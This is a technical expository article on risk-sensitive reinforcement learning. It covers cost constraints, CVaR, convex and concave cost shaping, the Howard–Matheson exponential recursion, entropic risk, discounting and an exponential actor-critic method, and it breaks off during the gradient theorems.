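# Risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning: exponential, barrier, soft-threshold and survival-function penalties on cost

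## How a cost is turned into a penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on its task. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

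An expected value does not measure how far single episodes stray from it. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the expected value, in the objective or in a constraint, with a quantity that also depends on that variation. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with an early meeting, who may prefer a route that is slower on average because the highway occasionally jams for hours. Howard and Matheson studied an exponential criterion for sequential decisions in 1972, before most work on reinforcement learning, and researchers in control, finance and operations research have since added many other criteria. Most of these criteria apply a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, and the choice of function determines which costs matter.

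### Costs and limits

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against folding safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for every hazardous event. Nobody can work out in advance which penalty weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight can stop the agent from learning anything. A fixed weight also ignores any requirement that the agent behave safely during training. They propose keeping the reward for the task separate from a cost for harm, and letting a human set a limit on the cost.

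The standard formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ ≥ 0 at each step t. The cumulative cost C is the sum of these costs over one episode, and the cost limit d is the largest cumulative cost that the designer regards as acceptable. The agent's problem is then:

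maximise E[total reward] subject to E[C] ≤ d

C is random because the environment is partly unpredictable and the policy may randomise its actions, but the constraint applies only to the average of C. This formulation is still the usual one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, defines safety as keeping the expected discounted cumulative cost below a threshold from every starting state. The examples below use d = 25, which *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports as the native limit of Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated control tasks.

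### Three policies with the same average cost

Suppose a delivery robot can follow any of three policies. The steady policy takes a slow route that always costs 20. The rare-disaster policy takes a shortcut that costs 10 in 95% of episodes and 210 in the other 5%. The borderline policy costs 14 or 26 with equal probability.

| Policy | Cumulative cost C | Average cost | Violation probability P(C > 25) | CVaR, worst 5% |
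|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 always | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rare-disaster | 10 (95%) or 210 (5%) | 20 | 0.05 | 210 |
| Borderline | 14 (50%) or 26 (50%) | 20 | 0.5 | 26 |

All three policies satisfy E[C] ≤ 25 with the same margin of 5, so an algorithm that uses only E[C] will choose the one that earns the most reward. If the shortcut saves time, that will be the rare-disaster policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes the standard constraint for treating infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

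The violation probability is the chance that an episode's cumulative cost exceeds the limit. A chance constraint requires this probability to stay below a chosen level, such as 0.1. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cumulative cost over a chosen fraction of the highest-cost episodes, here the worst 5% of all episodes. For the rare-disaster policy, the worst 5% are exactly the episodes with a disaster, so its CVaR is 210.

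CVaR needs some care when costs come in lumps. A common formula averages C over the episodes at or above its 95th percentile. The 95th percentile of the rare-disaster policy is 10, every episode costs at least 10, and so the formula returns the plain average of 20. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, restrict that formula to continuous random variables and define CVaR through an optimisation, which for costs reads:

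CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / 0.05 }

Here η is a trial threshold. Setting η = 10 for the rare-disaster policy gives 10 + (0.05 × 200) / 0.05 = 210, and no other threshold gives a lower value.

In the two right-hand columns of the table, the borderline policy is worst by violation probability, because it exceeds the limit in half of all episodes, though only by one unit, while the rare-disaster policy is worst by CVaR. Which ranking is right depends on what the cost represents. If 25 is the load at which a bridge collapses, an excess of 1 is as bad as an excess of 185, but if the cost counts injuries, an excess of 185 is much worse.

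### Shaping the cost before averaging

A shaping function h is an increasing function that converts an episode's cumulative cost C into a penalty. The shaped quantity E[h(C)] is the average penalty per episode. It equals the ordinary average cost when h(c) = c, and the probability of violating the cost limit when h is 0 up to the limit and 1 above it.

A designer can minimise E[h(C)], alone or together with a reward term, or maximise reward while requiring E[h(C)] ≤ ε for some bound ε. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form as its general statement of the safe-learning problem. Prashanth and Fu describe the usual way to enforce such a bound. The algorithm multiplies the shaped cost by a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and improves the policy on the combined score of reward and weighted cost. It raises λ when the estimated risk exceeds the bound and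 otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. λ changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust. The designer doesn't have to guess a penalty weight in advance, but the combined score is generally not convex in the policy's parameters, so the procedure can only be expected to find a local solution.

The bound ε is in the units of h, which may be hard to interpret. If h is strictly increasing, the designer can convert back to units of cost by computing h⁻¹(E[h(C)]), the certain cost that would carry the same penalty. Economists call this the certainty equivalent. With h(c) = c², the average squared cost is 400 for the steady policy, 436 for the borderline policy and 2,300 for the rare-disaster policy, so the certainty equivalents are 20, 20.9 and 48.0. A limit of 25 on the certainty equivalent rules out the rare-disaster policy but admits the other two, even though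 the borderline policy's cost exceeds 25 half the time.

A short calculation shows which parts of the cost distribution drive such numbers. Since C is never negative, a smooth h satisfies:

h(C) = h(0) + ∫₀^C h′(c) dc

The upper end of this integral is random. To make it fixed, integrate over all c from zero to infinity and count the slope h′(c) only where C > c. Now take the average over episodes. The average of a quantity that is 1 when C > c and 0 otherwise is the probability that C exceeds c. Written as a function of c, this probability is the survival function S(c). The slope is never negative, which allows averaging and integration to change places, and the result is:

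E[h(C)] = h(0) + ∫₀^∞ h′(c) S(c) dc

The slope of h at c is therefore the weight on the chance of exceeding c. For the plain average, the slope is 1 everywhere and the integral is the area under S, which is 20 for all three policies. The steady policy's survival function stays at 1 up to a cost of 20 and then drops to 0. The borderline policy's falls to 0.5 at 14 and to 0 at 26. The rare-disaster policy's falls to 0.05 at 10 and stays there until 210, and half of its total area lies between those two costs. With h(c) = c², the slope is 2c, and that range contributes 0.05 × (210² − 10²) = 2,200 of the policy's expected penalty of 2,300.

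The violation count is an extreme case, with all of its slope in one jump at the limit, so the integral reduces to S(25). Wherever h is flat, the survival function does not affect the penalty, however large the costs in that range.

### Convex and concave shaping

A function is convex if its slope never decreases, as with c², and concave if its slope never increases. Jensen's inequality states that for convex h, the average of h(C) is at least h(E[C]). If h is strictly convex, equality holds only when C never varies, so among all policies with an average cost of 20, a steady 20 has the lowest penalty and any spread raises it. In a gamble between two costs equally far from the average, the higher cost adds more penalty than the lower one removes. For concave h, the inequality reverses, and spread lowers the penalty.

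Risk aversion requires a convex function for costs, whereas the economics literature uses a concave one for income, because more income is better and more cost is worse. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the income case with a choice between a certain payment of 50 and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected payments are equal, but most people take the certain 50, and a concave utility function describes that preference. For costs, Bäuerle and Rieder show in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that, to second order, the certainty equivalent equals the average cost plus half the variance times h″/h′, with both derivatives taken at the average. A convex h therefore adds a penalty proportional to the variance, while a concave h subtracts from the average.

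The approximation is accurate when the spread of costs is small, but it can be far off for rare disasters. For h(c) = c² and an average cost of 20, the correction is the variance divided by 40. The borderline policy has a variance of 36, so the approximation gives 20.9, which matches the exact certainty equivalent. The rare-disaster policy has a variance of 1,900, so the approximation gives 67.5, while the exact value is 48.0.

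A designer can introduce a concave penalty by accident. Chemingui and colleagues mention cost clipping among the ordinary features of training, and clipping every cumulative cost at the limit amounts to using h(c) = min(c, 25), which is concave. The steady policy then scores 20 and the borderline policy 19.5. The rare-disaster policy scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 25 = 10.75, by far the best of the three, because clipping removes 185 units from the cost of each disaster.

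For these three policies the shape of h settles the ranking completely. Integrating the survival-function identity by parts gives:

E[h(C)] = h(0) + h′(0) E[C] + ∫₀^∞ h″(k) E[max(C − k, 0)] dk

E[max(C − k, 0)] is the expected excess of the cost over a level k. The first two terms are the same for all three policies, so only the integral can separate them. At every level k, the rare-disaster policy has an expected excess at least as large as the borderline policy's, which in turn is at least as large as the steady policy's. If h is convex then h″ is never negative, and the penalties must come out in that order, with the rare-disaster policy worst. A concave h produces the opposite order. (Where h has a kink instead of a second derivative, as clipping does, the same argument works with the change of slope at the kink.)

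No convex penalty can therefore reproduce the ranking by violation probability, which puts the borderline policy last. Reproducing it requires a function that rises steeply near the limit and is nearly flat on both sides. Soft thresholds, which are smooth S-shaped replacements for the violation count, have this form. They are convex below the limit and concave above it, and the concavity allows a cost of 210 to be penalized hardly more than a cost of 30.

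### Optimising an arbitrary penalty by gradient

A penalty is of little use unless an agent can be trained on it. One method works for practically any h and needs only sampled episodes. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and let p(θ) be the probability of one particular episode. That probability is a product of the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action taken, and the chance of each resulting state. Only the action probabilities depend on θ. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, differentiating the average penalty gives:

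∇E[h(C)] = E[ h(C) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the policy's probability of action aₜ in state sₜ. Prashanth and Fu call this the likelihood-ratio method. To use it, the agent runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each episode's penalty by the sum of that episode's log-probability gradients (the score), and averages the products. The update then makes actions that preceded a large penalty less probable.

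The formula uses only the value of h, not its derivative, so h can be discontinuous. It also needs no model of the environment. Prashanth and Fu apply it directly to a chance constraint, with h equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Their formula is the version to implement, because their printed algorithm multiplies the average indicator by the average score. In a batch of m independent episodes, that product is on average m times too small.

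The method's gradient estimates are noisy. If the robot chooses a route at the start of each episode, taking the shortcut with probability θ and the steady route otherwise, the violation probability is 0.05θ and its derivative is 0.05. At θ = 0.5, only one episode in 40 contains a disaster on average, and every other episode contributes zero to the estimate. About 36% of batches of 40 episodes contain no disaster, so their estimated gradient is zero and the agent receives no signal that the shortcut is dangerous. A convex penalty does not remove the noise. With h(c) = c², the true derivative is 1,900, but a single disaster contributes 88,200 before averaging. The variance of the estimate can also grow in proportion to the number of steps in an episode when one parameter affects them all.

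### Optimising an arbitrary penalty by dynamic programming

Dynamic programming, the classical method for sequential decisions, works backwards from the end of the episode and computes the best action in each state, assuming that all later actions will be the best available. This is straightforward for an average cost because past costs add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them.

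With a general h, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far as well as on the state of the world. Suppose the robot must minimize the probability of exceeding the cost limit and has one decision left, between a certain cost of 10 and a coin toss that costs either 0 or 22. If it has accumulated 14 in reaching this state, the certain option is better because it brings the total to 24, within the limit, while the toss exceeds the limit half the time. If it has accumulated 20 in reaching the same state, the toss is better because it stays within the limit half the time, while the certain option always exceeds it.

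The remedy is to make the accumulated cost part of the state. The augmented state is the pair (s, y), where s is the ordinary state and y is the cost so far. Each action with cost c(s, a) moves the second component from y to y + c(s, a). Nothing is charged along the way, and at the end the agent pays h(y). Write Vₙ(s, y) for the lowest achievable expected penalty with n steps remaining. Then:

V₀(s, y) = h(y)

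Vₙ(s, y) = min over a of E[ Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + c(s, a)) ]

where s′ is the next state. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that this recursion finds an optimal policy, and that the policy needs to know only the current state and the accumulated cost, with no further detail of the history. Their theorem covers every continuous, strictly increasing h when the step costs are positive and bounded and some technical conditions hold. The raw violation count falls outside it because it jumps. With finitely many states, actions and cost levels, however, the same backward calculation handles a jump without difficulty.

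Bäuerle and Rieder trace state augmentation to work by Kreps in 1977, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with bringing it to CVaR in 2011. CVaR is not of the form E[h(C)] for one fixed h, but it is defined as a minimum over a threshold η, which gives a family of such problems. The agent solves the augmented problem with h(c) = max(c − η, 0) for each η and keeps the best threshold. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the extra state component "stock" and uses it to optimise many other properties of the return distribution. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same construction for risk measures applied to the whole episode.

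Tracking accumulated cost enlarges the state space. If each of 1,000 steps costs either 0 or 1, the accumulated cost can take 1,001 values, and a table of the value function may need that many entries for every ordinary state. A flat stretch in h reduces this number. For the violation count with a limit of 25, all totals above 25 are equivalent, so 27 levels suffice. Discounted costs add another component to the state, since the agent must also track how much the next cost will count. The exponential function is the notable exception because the factor that depends on past cost separates from the rest, so the ordinary state is enough in the undiscounted problem.

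The likelihood-ratio gradient works without the augmented state. But a policy that does not observe y cannot make the switch in the coin-toss example, however it is trained. For a general h, it is therefore sensible to give the policy the accumulated cost as an additional input.

### Three meanings of "barrier"

Several later methods are called barrier methods, but the term covers three different constructions. In each, the penalty rises steeply as some quantity approaches a boundary, and the constructions differ in which quantity they use.

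A barrier on the average cost is a function of E[C], such as −log(1 − E[C]/d), which grows without bound as the average approaches the limit d. The three example policies have the same average cost, so this barrier equals log 5, about 1.61, for all of them. Such a barrier keeps the learning algorithm away from the limit on average cost but, like the constraint itself, accounts for rare disasters only through their effect on the average.

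A barrier on one episode's cost applies the function before averaging. The average of −log(1 − C/d), taken as infinite at and beyond the limit, is again 1.61 for the steady policy, but it is infinite for the other two because both sometimes exceed the limit of 25. This penalty is E[h(C)] with a very severe h, and it forbids all violations. It is also unworkable for learning from samples, because a single episode that reaches the limit makes the estimated penalty infinite. Designers who want the same effect use steep functions that stay finite. Chemingui and colleagues use the term "barrier penalty" for exponentials and powers of C, neither of which becomes infinite at the limit.

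A barrier on the state changes the step costs themselves. The robot might incur a growing penalty as it nears a ledge, or one large penalty when it falls. Ray and colleagues mention related definitions of safety that apply to individual states. In one, humans label certain states unsafe, and an agent is safe only if it never enters them. In another, each state has its own limit on expected cost. The three example policies can't be scored under such a barrier because the table gives only their total costs, not where or when those costs arose. A robot that scrapes along a wall for twenty consecutive steps and one that brushes it on twenty separate occasions can both finish with C = 20, so every function h assigns them the same penalty. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes them, the expected length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps.

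## Exponential utility in planning: the Howard–Matheson recursion

With an exponential penalty, an agent can plan without keeping a record of past costs. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) built the first planning methods of this kind for a decision maker with constant risk sensitivity, meaning someone who would pay the same premium to swap a gamble for a certain cost however much they had already spent. They gave a backward recursion for problems of finite duration and a separate procedure for problems that never end. They maximised reward, so the formulas below restate their method for costs.

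### The multiplicative recursion

Take the shaping function h(c) = exp(βc) with β > 0. Suppose an agent has accumulated a cost y and will incur a further random cost R before the episode ends. Its expected penalty is:

E[exp(β(y + R))] = exp(βy) × E[exp(βR)]

The agent already knows y, so that factor comes out of the average. It multiplies the penalty of every action equally, so it cannot change which action is best. The agent can therefore ignore y and minimise E[exp(βR)].

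Write Wₙ(s) for the lowest achievable value of E[exp(βR)] from state s with n steps remaining. The cost of the next step splits off in the same way, which gives:

W₀(s) = 1

Wₙ(s) = min over a of exp(βc(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₙ₋₁(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Because probabilities are never negative, lowering W at any next state never raises the sum, so it is safe to optimise the later steps first. In the general recursion's notation, Vₙ(s, y) = exp(βy)Wₙ(s), so a table of Wₙ over ordinary states is enough.

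In the earlier coin-toss example, a robot with an exponential penalty chooses the certain cost of 10 regardless of the cost it has already accumulated, because the toss has a higher average cost and more spread.

The computation is no harder than ordinary planning. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, put it at the order of H × A × S² operations for H steps, A actions and S states. The exponentials can overflow, though. Standard double-precision arithmetic fails once βC passes about 709, so it is better to store Uₙ(s) = (1/β) log Wₙ(s), which is in units of cost:

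Uₙ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βUₙ₋₁(s′)) }

### A two-step example

Suppose a robot has to reach an upper floor. From the lobby it can take a lift, which costs 15 and ends the episode, or walk down a corridor to a junction at a cost of 6. At the junction it can take a ramp, which always costs 10, or the stairs, which cost 4 with probability 0.9 and 44 with probability 0.1. The stairs cost 8 on average, so taking the corridor and then the stairs has the lowest average cost, 14.

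The recursion starts at the junction. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.9 exp(0.04) + 0.1 exp(0.44) = 1.092 for the stairs and exp(0.1) = 1.105 for the ramp, so the stairs are better. Taking the corridor to the junction multiplies the stairs' penalty by exp(0.06), which gives 1.160, slightly less than the lift's exp(0.15) = 1.162.

| β | Stairs | Ramp | Corridor, then the better option | Lift | Best plan |
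|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.092 | 1.105 | 1.160 | 1.162 | Corridor, stairs |
| 0.015 | 1.149 | 1.162 | 1.257 | 1.252 | Lift |
| 0.05 | 2.002 | 1.649 | 2.226 | 2.117 | Lift |

The lift becomes the best first action when β reaches about 0.012, but a robot already at the junction would choose the stairs until β reaches about 0.022. Between those values, the robot avoids the junction because it would take the stairs from there, and their risk outweighs the saving.

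### Problems without an end

In a process that never stops, the total cost usually grows without limit, so Howard and Matheson used its growth per step. For a fixed policy, each step multiplies the vector of W values by a matrix with entries P(s′ | s) exp(βc(s)). Over many steps, the growth factor per step approaches a constant λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the risk-adjusted cost per step is g = (1/β) log λ.

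Their policy iteration alternates between two calculations. To evaluate the current policy, it solves

exp(β(g + v(s))) = Σ P(s′ | s) exp(β(c(s) + v(s′)))

for g and for a relative value v(s) in each state, with v fixed at zero in one of them. It then switches each state to the action that makes the right-hand side smallest, and repeats. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list the conditions: finitely many states and actions, and, under every stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step), a chain without fixed cycles in which every state can reach every other. If the agent can leave some states for good, the optimal cost per step may depend on the starting state. A small chance of lingering in an expensive state can then dominate the exponential average, even though the agent almost surely leaves in the end.

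### The entropic risk measure

The certainty equivalent of the exponential penalty is called the entropic risk measure:

ρ_β(C) = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]

The logarithm is increasing, so ranking policies by ρ_β(C) is the same as ranking them by E[exp(βC)]. For small β:

ρ_β(C) ≈ E[C] + (β/2) Var(C)

For the exponential, the ratio h″/h′ is β at every level of cost, and this is the constant risk sensitivity that Howard and Matheson assumed. Marthe and colleagues note that the formula is exact for a normal distribution. As β approaches zero, ρ_β(C) approaches the average cost, and as β grows without limit it approaches the largest cost that has any positive probability. (Sign conventions differ between papers. Marthe and colleagues apply the measure to rewards, so their risk-averse agent has a negative β.)

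| Policy | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rare-disaster | 21.0 | 37.7 | 150.1 | 207.0 |
| Borderline | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 25.3 |

The rare-disaster policy ranks last, as it does under any convex penalty, but its margin depends almost entirely on β. It scores 21.0 at β = 0.001, barely above the steady policy, and 150.1 at β = 0.05, where the variance formula gives only 67.5.

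When β is large, the score of the rare-disaster policy is close to 210 − log(20)/β, where 1/20 is the probability of the disaster. The score depends on this probability only through a logarithm, so halving the probability would lower the score at β = 0.05 only from 150.1 to 136.3.

Choosing β is therefore difficult. Suppose a designer requires ρ_β(C) ≤ 25. The rare-disaster policy meets this requirement for β below about 0.0041. The borderline policy, which exceeds the limit in half of all episodes, meets it until β reaches about 0.69. The limit of 25 does not determine which β to use.

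The measure also depends on the scale of the costs. If every cost doubles, the rare-disaster policy's score at β = 0.05 more than doubles, from 150.1 to 360.1, and keeping the old comparisons requires halving β. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, call this a serious practical limitation, along with the lack of a clear relation between β and measures such as CVaR. Marthe and colleagues reply that designers often rescale rewards to a standard range anyway, which partly solves the problem with units, but designers must still choose β for that range.

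### Robustness to a wrong model

A second formula for the same quantity gives β a more concrete meaning. Let P be the probability model used in planning and Q an altered model. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the models agree, grows as they diverge, and is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. Then:

ρ_β(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

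An imaginary adversary changes the model to maximize the expected cost minus a penalty for each departure from P. A larger β makes the penalty smaller.

The proof is short. Define Q* by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(βC) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Then log(Q*/P) = βC − βρ_β(C). Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every Q with finite KL(Q‖P):

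E_Q[C] − (1/β) KL(Q‖P) = ρ_β(C) − (1/β) KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so Q* is the adversary's best choice. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* give the identity with a minimum and a plus sign, which suits a risk-averse agent with rewards. The version above is correct for costs with β > 0.

For the rare-disaster policy, the adversary raises the probability of disaster from 5% to 6.0% at β = 0.001, to 28% at β = 0.01 and to 99.9% at β = 0.05. In the last case, the expected cost under the altered model is 209.8, and subtracting the charge of 59.7 gives the score of 150.1. A designer who suspects that disasters could be twice as frequent as in the original model can set β to about 0.0037, which raises the probability from 5% to 10%. The probability of disaster is easier to think about than β itself, but this value of β corresponds to a doubling only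 for this policy.

Rearranging the dual formula gives a guarantee for any real environment Q:

E_Q[C] ≤ ρ_β(C) + (1/β) KL(Q‖P)

A policy with a low entropic score therefore has a limited average cost under every model close to P. In the planning problem, the adversary can change the transition probabilities at each step and is penalized each time it does, so the recursion also describes a game between the agent and a hostile environment. At the junction in the two-step example, with β = 0.05, the adversary raises the probability of the high-cost outcome on the stairs from 10% to 45%.

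The guarantee has a large gap because it does not cover events to which P gives zero probability. The adversary would incur an infinite penalty for giving such an event positive probability, so it never does. The steady policy scores exactly 20 at every β, even under a model that leaves out the possibility of a crash. The entropic measure protects against wrong probabilities for outcomes the designer has thought of, but it cannot compensate for outcomes missing from the model.

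### Why only the exponential works this way

Suppose that adding a known amount k to every outcome always raises the certainty equivalent by exactly k. A reading note on the 1972 paper, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), calls this the delta property and states that it forces the utility to be linear or exponential. A smooth, strictly increasing h allows a short proof. Past costs can leave every comparison between gambles unchanged only if h(c + k) ranks gambles as h(c) does, and two functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

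h(c + k) = a(k) h(c) + b(k)

Differentiating with respect to c gives h′(c + k) = a(k) h′(c). Setting c = 0 gives a(k) = h′(k)/h′(0), so h′(c + k) h′(0) = h′(c) h′(k). The only smooth positive functions h′ with this property are constant multiples of exp(βc). If β = 0, h is linear. Otherwise h is an exponential, up to a constant factor and shift.

The result requires the recursion to work in every decision problem, since a particular problem may have so few possible costs that another h also works. Costs must be undiscounted and the state must be the ordinary one, because Bäuerle and Rieder can handle other functions by tracking accumulated cost. The measure must also be law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the total cost. Su and colleagues state that the entropic measure is the only law-invariant risk measure that satisfies the tower property, which says that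 applying the measure to the risk remaining after the first step gives the risk of the total cost. The plain average and the worst case are the two limits of the entropic measure.

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, prove that the entropic objective for undiscounted total reward has an optimal policy that needs no memory or randomisation, so the agent does not change its behaviour in response to past costs. They report that for quantiles and CVaR, the memory an optimal policy needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent following such a policy can also become reckless after a run of bad luck, as the robot in the coin-toss example did once it had accumulated a cost of 20.

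### What discounting changes

Many reinforcement-learning problems multiply a cost incurred t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. For an average cost this leaves a stationary optimal policy. For the exponential of the discounted total it generally does not. After one step, the remaining cost is γ times the discounted cost counted afresh from the new state, so the agent faces the same kind of problem with βγ in place of β:

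W(s; β) = min over a of exp(βc(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′; βγ)

After t steps the effective risk parameter is βγᵗ, so the agent becomes steadily less risk-averse and may choose a different action when it returns to the same state. It still doesn't need to track accumulated cost, but it does need to know how much time has passed.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Restated in costs, the agent chooses between two gambles in every round. Gamble f costs 1 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 3. Gamble g costs 4 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, an average of 3.6. Discounting gives each round a quarter of the weight of the one before. With β = 1, the first round gives an entropic cost of 4.33 for f and 3.90 for g, so g is better. In the second round the effective parameter is 0.25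 and the undiscounted entropic costs are 3.48 for f and 3.74 for g, so f is better, and it remains better in every later round. The optimal plan is to choose g once and then f forever. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states the optimal policy eventually becomes stationary.

The nested, or recursive, version restores a stationary policy by applying the risk measure afresh at every step:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)) }

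The nested objective keeps β fixed and multiplies the risk-adjusted future cost by γ. In Jaquette's example, minimising this objective gives g in every round, while minimising the average cost always gives f. Without discounting, the nested and whole-episode objectives are the same.

With discounting, the nested value and the entropic risk of the discounted total can differ widely, because the nested value depends on when uncertainty resolves. Suppose the rare-disaster cost of 10 or 210 arrives in ten steps, with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The entropic risk of the discounted total is 22.5. The nested value is 52.3 if the agent learns the cost on the last step and 25.3 if it learns it on the first. The distribution of the total cost is the same in both cases, so the nested value is not determined by that distribution alone.

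Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, treat the whole-episode and nested objectives as separate modelling choices. A whole-episode objective can allow an agent to enter a dangerous state if the risk of the full episode stays acceptable. The nested objective discourages such visits at each step, which may suit a safety-critical application or may be too cautious. The whole-episode objective is the more natural choice for limiting an episode's cumulative cost because it describes the quantity being limited.

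### Stationary policies without discounting

Su and colleagues recover stationary policies for the whole-episode version by dropping the discount, so the effective β no longer changes over time. Their episodes have no fixed length, so the best action doesn't depend on how many steps remain. They assume that the agent eventually reaches an end state under every stationary policy, and prove that a stationary, deterministic policy is optimal whenever the optimal exponential value is finite.

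The requirement that entropic risk be finite can restrict β even in a simple problem. People often justify a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and the two give the same expected total cost. Su and colleagues compare them in a problem with one state and one action, which in cost terms has a cost of 0.2 per step. The discounted total is always 2, so its entropic risk is 2 at every β. With random stopping, the total averages 2 but varies with the length of the episode. Its entropic risk is 2.7 at β = 0.25 and 6.1 at β = 0.5, and it becomes infinite once β reaches about 0.53. At that point 0.9 × exp(0.2β) reaches 1, so the exponential penalty grows with each extra step as fast as the probability of getting that far shrinks. A risk-averse agent that uses a discount factor in place of random stopping therefore ignores the risk of a long episode.

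When the value is finite, the usual planning methods need only small changes, and Su and colleagues give versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. Policy iteration needs a starting policy with a finite penalty, and they have no practical way of finding one, so they use linear programming when they search over many values of β. That search lets a designer specify a tail fraction instead of β, through a related measure called entropic value at risk. They tested this approach on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching a capital of 7. In each resulting policy, the stake depends only on current capital. With a tail fraction of 0.2 the gambler never bets, with 0.4 it stakes 1 whenever its capital exceeds 1, and with 0.9 it makes larger bets.

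## Learning with an exponential objective: a 2026 actor-critic

The Howard–Matheson recursion requires the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). An agent that learns from experience has only the episodes it has run. The exponential objective also depends mostly on high-cost episodes, which a small sample often lacks.

### Why small samples mislead

The obvious estimate of entropic risk averages exp(βC) over a batch of episodes, takes the logarithm and divides by β. The average of exp(βC) is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimated risk is too low on average. For the rare-disaster policy at β = 0.05, the true value is 150.1, but the estimate from a batch of 16 episodes averages about 94. A batch contains no disaster with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44, and the estimate is then 10, half the steady policy's score. A single disaster in the batch raises it to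 154.6.

Gradient estimates have the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.5 and applies the likelihood-ratio method to exp(βC). An episode with a disaster contributes about 72,600 to the gradient estimate, while every other episode contributes either 3.3 or −5.4. The true derivative is about 1,815. In batches without a disaster, where the violation count gave a gradient of zero, the estimate averages −1.2, which has the wrong sign, so the update makes the shortcut more likely.

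The noise grows quickly with β. If C is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of exp(βC) divided by its squared mean is exp(β²σ²) − 1. With σ = 20, this ratio is 1.7 at β = 0.05, 54 at β = 0.1 and about 8,100 at β = 0.15. The number of episodes needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio.

### Learning from single steps

Actor-critic methods avoid weighting whole episodes. They train two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the cost still to come. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) developed such a method, rsEAC, for the entropic risk measure. rsEAC maximises reward, so its risk-averse agents have a negative β. The formulas and parameter values below reverse the paper's signs to suit costs.

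The critic cannot apply the entropic recursion directly to sampled transitions. With one sampled next state in place of the average, (1/β) log exp(βU(s′)) equals U(s′), so averaging many updates gives the ordinary expected cost. For the stairs in the two-step example, the critic would converge to the expected cost of 8, while the entropic cost at β = 0.05 is 13.9.

One remedy is to return to the multiplicative recursion and learn the exponential itself. Let Q(s, a) be the entropic cost to come after taking action a in state s, and let Z(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)). Then:

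Z(s, a) = exp(βc(s, a)) × E[Z(s′, a′)]

The average is now outermost, so each sampled transition gives an unbiased target, but the targets can be extremely large or small. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to output Z on CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. They used two risk-averse settings, β = 0.1 and β = 1, and two risk-seeking settings of the same magnitude. In the risk-averse runs, the values and gradients shrank almost to zero. In the risk-seeking runs, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of DQN, a standard risk-neutral method. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

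### Two gradient theorems

The actor needs the gradient of entropic risk with respect to its parameters θ. Granados and Pacheco express it through "twisted" versions of the environment and the policy:

p*(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′))

π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s; θ) exp(βQ(s, a))

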